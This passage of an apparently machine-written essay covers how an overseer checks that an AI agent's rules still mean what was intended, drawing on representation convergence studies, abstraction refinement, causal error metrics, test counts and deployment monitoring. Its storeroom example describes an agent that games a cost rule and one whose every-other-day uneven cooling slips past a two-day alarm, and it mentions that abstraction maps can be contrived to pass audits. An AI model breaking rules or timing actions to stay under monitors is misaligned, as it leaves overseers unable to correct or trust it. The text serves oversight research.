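In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but adds that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging towards.

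Part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common similarity scores rise with a network's width even if the representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers and deeper networks have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which image belonged to which text, recomputed the best match many times, and counted only similarity above a level that the shuffled data almost never reached.

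They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. The correction lowered the correlation between the language model's capability and a standard measure of overall similarity (linear centred kernel alignment) from 0.86 to 0.45. For a second measure, the number of an item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, the correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

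Others dispute how local this agreement is. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connects all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links and counts the links that two models share. This measure covers the whole set of items, and it also tends to rise with capability after the correction. The trend flattens when the lengths of the shared links must also match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the correction can remove a trend when it is applied to the best match over layers, so convergence in overall similarity remains an open question.

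Agreement about neighbours is useful to an overseer, but a rule also needs a boundary, and similar neighbours don't determine where that boundary lies. Two models could agree that a shove is more like a punch than a handshake and still disagree about whether a shove counts as harm.

Similar representations may not lead to similar decisions either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It finds that the models converge mainly in how they process the input, not in the later computation that produces an answer. They are most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones (similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612), so some of the similarity comes from shared architecture.

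*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an objection to all such comparisons. If an internal state responds to two things, correlations can't show whether it represents one of them or "either one". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and the storeroom agent has a version of it. Two agents trained on the same days could have identical representations that both stand for the corridor.

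Comparisons with people address the dispute more directly. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five language models rate 766 words from spoken stories on ten dimensions, such as space, causality and emotion. They also used the ratings to predict how the brain activity of 22 listeners followed the speaker's. Larger models were closer to people on both measures, but gaps remained, the largest in animacy, emotion and socialness. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) finds that, among models that take pictures as well as text, larger ones are closer to human judgements of similarity before any training on those judgements.

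These results count against the idea that greater capability by itself makes a model's concepts less human, at least at the scales tested. The remaining gaps fit Yudkowsky's expectation that concepts tied to human inner life are harder to share, although animacy is a fact about the world, not the thinker. But all these models learned from material produced by people, much of it about people. None of these studies tested a system that learned mostly from its own experiments or had far more knowledge than any human, and such a system would be less likely to use human categories.

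## Testing whether a rule still means what was intended

An audit of the storeroom can begin by checking the log against a second set of thermometers. If they show 10 °C while the log shows 8 °C, the translation is wrong, and further tests that rely on the log are pointless until someone moves the sensors. If the readings agree, the overseer still has to find out whether H is the right concept and whether the agent uses it.

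### Splitting a concept that fails

Two low-level states with the same label but different outcomes, such as the settings (8, 8, 8, 8) and (9, 9, 9, 5), show that a concept is too coarse. Engineers who verify programs and computer chips can automatically find such cases and refine the description. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, merge a program's states into classes. Their simplified model allows a step from one class to another if at least one member of the first can move to a member of the second. It therefore allows everything the real program can do, and usually more.

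If nothing forbidden can happen in the simplified model, the program is safe too. Otherwise the algorithm takes a path in the model that leads to the forbidden event and checks whether the program can follow it. If it can, the program has a bug. If not, the path is spurious, so the algorithm splits a class to remove that path and starts again.

Suppose we want to prove that a traffic light always turns red again, but we have merged green and yellow into "go". Because green leads to yellow, the simplified light can stay in "go" forever, which the real light can't do. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes the problem.

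To decide where to split, the algorithm follows the spurious path in the real program until it gets stuck. In one example, states 1 to 12 form four classes of three, and the simplified model has a path through all four. The real program gets as far as state 9 in the third class, but only state 7, which the program can't reach, leads to the fourth. The algorithm therefore puts 7 and 9 in different classes.

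In the storeroom, the class "H at most 8" contains (9, 9, 9, 5), so the simplified model has a path from obeying the rule to spoiled goods. If the coolers can only act evenly, this path is spurious. Separating even from uneven settings is then enough to prove that the rule protects the goods, and the overseer can keep the rule unchanged. If each zone has its own dial, the path is real. A verification program would stop and report a bug, but the overseer can split the permitted class and forbid the part where goods spoil.

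| Round | What the rule permits | Permitted setting that spoils goods | Question that splits the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H at most 8 | (9, 9, 9, 5) | Is zone 1 above 8 °C? |
| 2 | Also zone 1 at most 8 | (5, 9, 9, 9) | Is zone 2 above 8 °C? |
| 3 | Also zone 2 at most 8 | (7, 7, 9, 9) | Is zone 3 above 8 °C? |
| 4 | Also zone 3 at most 8 | (7, 8, 8, 9) | Is zone 4 above 8 °C? |
| 5 | Also zone 4 at most 8 | None | – |

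By the end, the condition on H is redundant, because the mean can't exceed 8 °C if no zone does. The overseer has arrived at the rule "W must be 0", where W is the share of zones above 8 °C, without having to think of W in advance.

The number of rounds depends heavily on the question chosen. Asking about the warmest zone would have taken only one round. Forbidding only the exact setting that failed would take far longer, since thermostats that go from 0 to 20 °C in steps of 0.1 °C allow 1.6 billion settings. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest split that removes a given spurious path is NP-hard, so no known fast method always finds it. They use a fast method that may split more than necessary. The process always ends if the number of states is finite, because no class can be smaller than a single state. Three rounds of splitting found a previously unknown bug in a Fujitsu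 multimedia processor that two other verification programs had failed to handle.

Removing one path to an error may leave paths of other lengths to the same error, as *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) notes. If outcomes are partly random, the algorithm may have to split several classes at once, according to *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008). *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses refinement to look for the causes of an event, splitting a state whenever it can't find a cause in the coarse model. It proves that any cause it finds there is also a cause in the detailed model.

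All these guarantees depend on the low-level model. If the engineers forgot that an open door lets in damp, no amount of splitting by temperature will reveal the omission. An overseer without a complete model can instead sample pairs of real states that have the same label, set up each one, and compare the results. If two outcomes differ under the same conditions, the concept is too coarse. If they all match, the overseer's predictions could still be wrong. For example, an overseer who believed that S = 1 − W would find that settings with the same W always spoil the same share of goods, but would predict the wrong share unless exactly half the zones were too warm.

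### Which measure of error to trust

The overseer therefore also has to compare predictions with outcomes, and some ways of scoring the comparison miss serious errors. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, published in July 2026, tested more than thirty measures on ten systems whose correct high-level descriptions are known, including a gas, predators and their prey, heat flow, a magnet, a gene network, a small language-model-style network and the MOS 6502 processor. The researchers also created cases where the description is wrong, for example by compressing the gas until the ideal gas law no longer holds, or by fixing one bit of the processor's main register at 0.

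They propose a measure called the causal abstraction error:

error = average of d( High(σ(u), j), τ(Low(u, i)) ),

where the average runs over randomly drawn contexts u, high-level interventions j, and realisations i of j. A second version draws i first and translates it upward. Both versions also disturb variables that the high-level model ignores, and count any effect on the outcome as an error. In the storeroom, this means changing the corridor thermometer at random. Nothing happens to the goods in the original building, but in the one that draws its air from the corridor, the error rises.

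The researchers scaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and required it to give correct descriptions a score of at most 0.10 and incorrect ones at least 0.15. Measures based on causal abstraction separated the two best. Many of the others compare only outputs or correlations, and some gave poor scores even to correct descriptions.

The researchers then built six small models with flaws that are invisible in ordinary use. The table shows which flaws each of three causal measures detected over 100 runs.

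| Flaw in the high-level model | Interchange intervention accuracy | New error, ignored variables left alone | New error, ignored variables disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a resource that affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Ignores a backup path to the outcome | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Gets an intermediate value wrong and compensates later | Missed | Found | Found |
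| Credits an effect to a variable that has none | Found | Found | Found |
| Is wrong only about states that never arise naturally | Found | Found | Found |
| Leaves out the effect of one variable on another | Missed | Found | Found |

Checking outputs isn't enough, because a model can have a compensating flaw. Suppose the real system doubles x to get m, then adds 3, while an incorrect model triples x to get m, takes two thirds of the result, and adds 3. For x = 3, both output 9, but the true m is 6 and the model's m is 9. Interchange intervention accuracy only checks the final output, so it can't detect the difference. A rule that the model's m must not exceed 8 would then forbid x = 3, which is harmless because the true m is 6.

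The new measure was the only one to find all six flaws. This is good evidence that an audit should disturb the variables the overseer thinks are irrelevant, but it comes mainly from the six small models, because most of the ten larger systems have no such variables. The same researchers designed the measure, the systems and the flaws, and they suggest that future versions of the benchmark could include blind evaluations. The measure also doesn't prevent someone from constructing an abstraction map complicated enough to pass.

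### How many tests are enough

Thirty interventions were usually enough to detect an incorrect description, although the gas needed more. This is encouraging, but the number needed depends on how common the errors are. In a further experiment, networks ranked the items in a list, and the description was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. The number of tests needed for a 95% chance of detection grew in proportion to the length of the list, at about 2.5 tests per item, and didn't depend on the network's complexity.

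In general, if a share p of realisations is harmful, the probability that n independent random tests miss them all is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share that is harmful | Chance that 100 tests miss it | Tests needed to bring that below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 29,956 |

With a harmful share of 1%, thirty tests would miss every harmful realisation 74% of the time.

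These numbers describe the settings the tester chose, which may differ from the ones the agent chooses. Suppose 299 settings drawn from the human operators' habits all turn out to be harmless. The overseer can then be 95% confident that less than 1% of what the operators do is harmful. But by the change-of-distribution bound, an agent that picks some settings 100 times as often as they did could still do harm every day. To be sure that such an agent's rate of harm stays below 1%, the overseer would have to show that less than 0.01% of what the operators do is harmful, which would take about 30,000 tests with only harmless results.

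It helps to draw tests from everything the agent can do instead of from past behaviour. If each zone can have any whole-number temperature from 4 to 12 °C, 3,525 settings keep H at or below 8, and 2,900 of them spoil something. A single random draw from these permitted settings has an 82% chance of revealing that the rule fails. The storeroom is an easy case. In a system with thousands of dials, the harmful combinations might be far too rare to find by chance.

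The overseer can also search for failures by changing a setting in small steps and keeping the changes that make the outcome worse than predicted. Sharp thresholds make this difficult. Small changes from (6, 6, 6, 6) spoil nothing, so they don't show which direction leads to a failure. It may work better to give the agent its real objectives in a simulated storeroom and inspect what it chooses. An agent that saves money by cooling unevenly would quickly find (9, 9, 9, 5).

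If a search finds a harmful setting that the rule allows, the rule has failed. A search that finds none may have been too short or started in the wrong place, or a change in electricity prices may later make a different setting attractive. To show that no harmful setting exists, the overseer has to check every setting or prove that the rule excludes the harmful ones, as in the last round of splitting. Either way, the result applies only to the storeroom as modelled.

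### Testing what the agent uses

If W is the right concept, the agent must also act on W and not on something that only resembled it in training. Swaps between inputs can help show this if the tester holds some of them back from the search for a match. A match that fails on the held-back swaps is not reliable enough to certify the rule. Success on them is necessary but not sufficient for certification, as Sutter and colleagues conclude from parasite features.

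A tester should also report how uncertain the score is. If 95 of 100 random swaps succeed, the true rate could easily be from 89% to 98%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy as a single number, although it depends on a sample of swaps and often on a search that involves chance.

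Their title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it made no correction for the number of places examined. For neural networks, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the whole analysis on networks that can't contain the concept, such as copies with random weights. If r out of B copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

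(r + 1) / (B + 1).

The p-value is the probability that the trained network would rank so high by luck if it were no different from the copies. If none of 20 copies does as well, the p-value is 1/21, just under 5%. A tester can also randomise only one block of the network, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained copy. These controls test different things, and several need little enough compute to run on large models.

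Random copies give a useful check on the search, but a wrong match could easily beat them all. The corridor agent would probably pass even with a match that mistakes the corridor reading for room temperature, because its training made that reading control the coolers.

Another test is to remove the supposed variable from the activations. If the agent still cools as before, it may not use the variable, or it may have a backup. Suppose the agent stores the room temperature in two places and can work from either. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, but removing both would leave the agent unable to respond to the room. Researchers call this the hydra effect. A removal that changes nothing is therefore evidence against a match, but doesn't rule one out. If the removal does change the commands, something in that part of the network matters, but it could be the corridor reading rather than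 the room temperature.

Several explanations may pass all these tests. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one. They also show that, if at least one explanation fits perfectly, asking fewer questions can never reduce the number that fit perfectly. An auditor who drops the awkward interventions may therefore get a cleaner result but leave more explanations open.

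### Uncertainty about concepts as a warning

When the training data fit several meanings of a word, an agent tends to settle on one and assign it high confidence, although it could in principle remain unsure which is right. For example, a car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops when it should, so training does not penalise its certainty.

In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues train a group of networks to choose the right actions while differing as much as possible in the concepts they assign. One network might label every pedestrian and red light "red light", while another labels them all "pedestrian". Averaging their predictions gives each of these labels a probability of one half, but leaves no doubt about green lights, because no other label fits them. The overseer can then see which concepts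 the training has left open without labelling any of them. Marconato and colleagues report that this made three kinds of neuro-symbolic system less overconfident on four data sets and helped choose which examples people should label.

The same method would help with the two crates. A group that included both the correct and the swapped reading would give every crate a 50% chance of being frozen. That even split would warn the overseer before anyone added the rule that frozen crates go in the freezer. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that an even split is the right answer when the data can't distinguish the possible meanings, and lists two other ways to reach it.

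In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a group of networks identified birds from features such as leg colour. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, five networks gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 that its legs were grey, and the system named the wrong species. Across the test set, the correlation between disagreement about the species and correctness was about −0.47. Disagreement is therefore a useful but unreliable warning of error, because the networks can also agree on a wrong answer.

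Agreement between networks is even harder to interpret. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) finds that networks trained to disagree did so only when the shortcut in the data was strong, and that on one data set they began to agree more later in training. Larger groups are also more likely to contain networks that make the same predictions. If every network in the group has learned to follow the corridor thermometer, they will all make confident predictions about the room temperature, even when the corridor and the room differ.

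### Monitoring after deployment

Tests before deployment cover a limited range of conditions and actions, so the overseer should write that range down. Felekis and colleagues evaluate an abstraction over a stated set of environments and a stated set of interventions, and the overseer can state both for a rule. For the storeroom, they might be "outside temperatures from −5 to 25 °C" and "no zone more than 1 °C from the mean". A monitor can then check every day that the storeroom is within both limits, even if nobody can measure the abstraction error directly.

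The simulated gas in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* shows why the range matters. In the simulation's units, the ideal gas law had an error of 0.02 at a density of 0.05 and an error of about 1 at densities above 0.45. The law also failed at low temperatures, where the particles cluster. A monitor could detect both problems from density and temperature. But the error was 0.59 when the gas was out of equilibrium, apparently without any change in density or starting temperature, so a monitor that tracked only those two quantities would not detect this failure.

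For the same reason, the storeroom's monitor should watch for several signs. Unusual weather and uneven zones are easy to record. Activations far outside their range in testing, or growing disagreement among a group of networks, may reveal a change inside the agent. The most direct sign is a gap between predicted and actual spoilage, but it appears only after some of the goods have been lost.

Suppose the operators chose uneven settings at random on 1% of days, and the monitor raises an alarm after two uneven days in a row. With the operators in charge, the alarm would sound about once in 28 years. If an agent starts to cool unevenly every day, the alarm sounds after two days of losses. But an agent that cools unevenly every other day never triggers it, so the monitor should also count uneven days over longer periods.

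Most alarms are less clear-cut. Suppose the storeroom leaves its tested range on one day in 1,000, and the monitor detects 95% of these departures but also sounds on 2% of normal days. Only about one alarm in 22 is real. With seven or so false alarms a year, the overseer could reasonably return to even cooling for a day each time, but probably not empty the building. If the response is too disruptive, people will start to ignore the alarm or raise its threshold until it misses real departures.

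When a test or an alarm reveals a real problem, the first step is to restrict the agent to actions that are still known to be safe, such as setting every zone to 6 °C. The permanent repair depends on what failed.

| What the overseer finds | Likely problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Independent thermometers disagree with the log | Wrong translation | Move or recalibrate the sensors |
| Same label, different outcomes | Concept too coarse | Split the concept, or link the dials |
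| An ignored variable changes the outcome | Missing variable | Add it to the overseer's model |
| Commands follow the corridor when it differs from the room | Wrong concept in the agent | Retrain on days when the two differ |
| Networks disagree about a concept | Training left its meaning open | Label the disputed cases |
| The agent has the right concept and the facts, but breaks the rule | Disregard | Remove its access to the forbidden action |

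After the repair, the overseer has to test again with new cases. An agent retrained on the days it failed will probably pass on those days, whether or not it has learned the concept. The old results may also no longer hold, because retraining can change how the agent represents concepts it previously got right.
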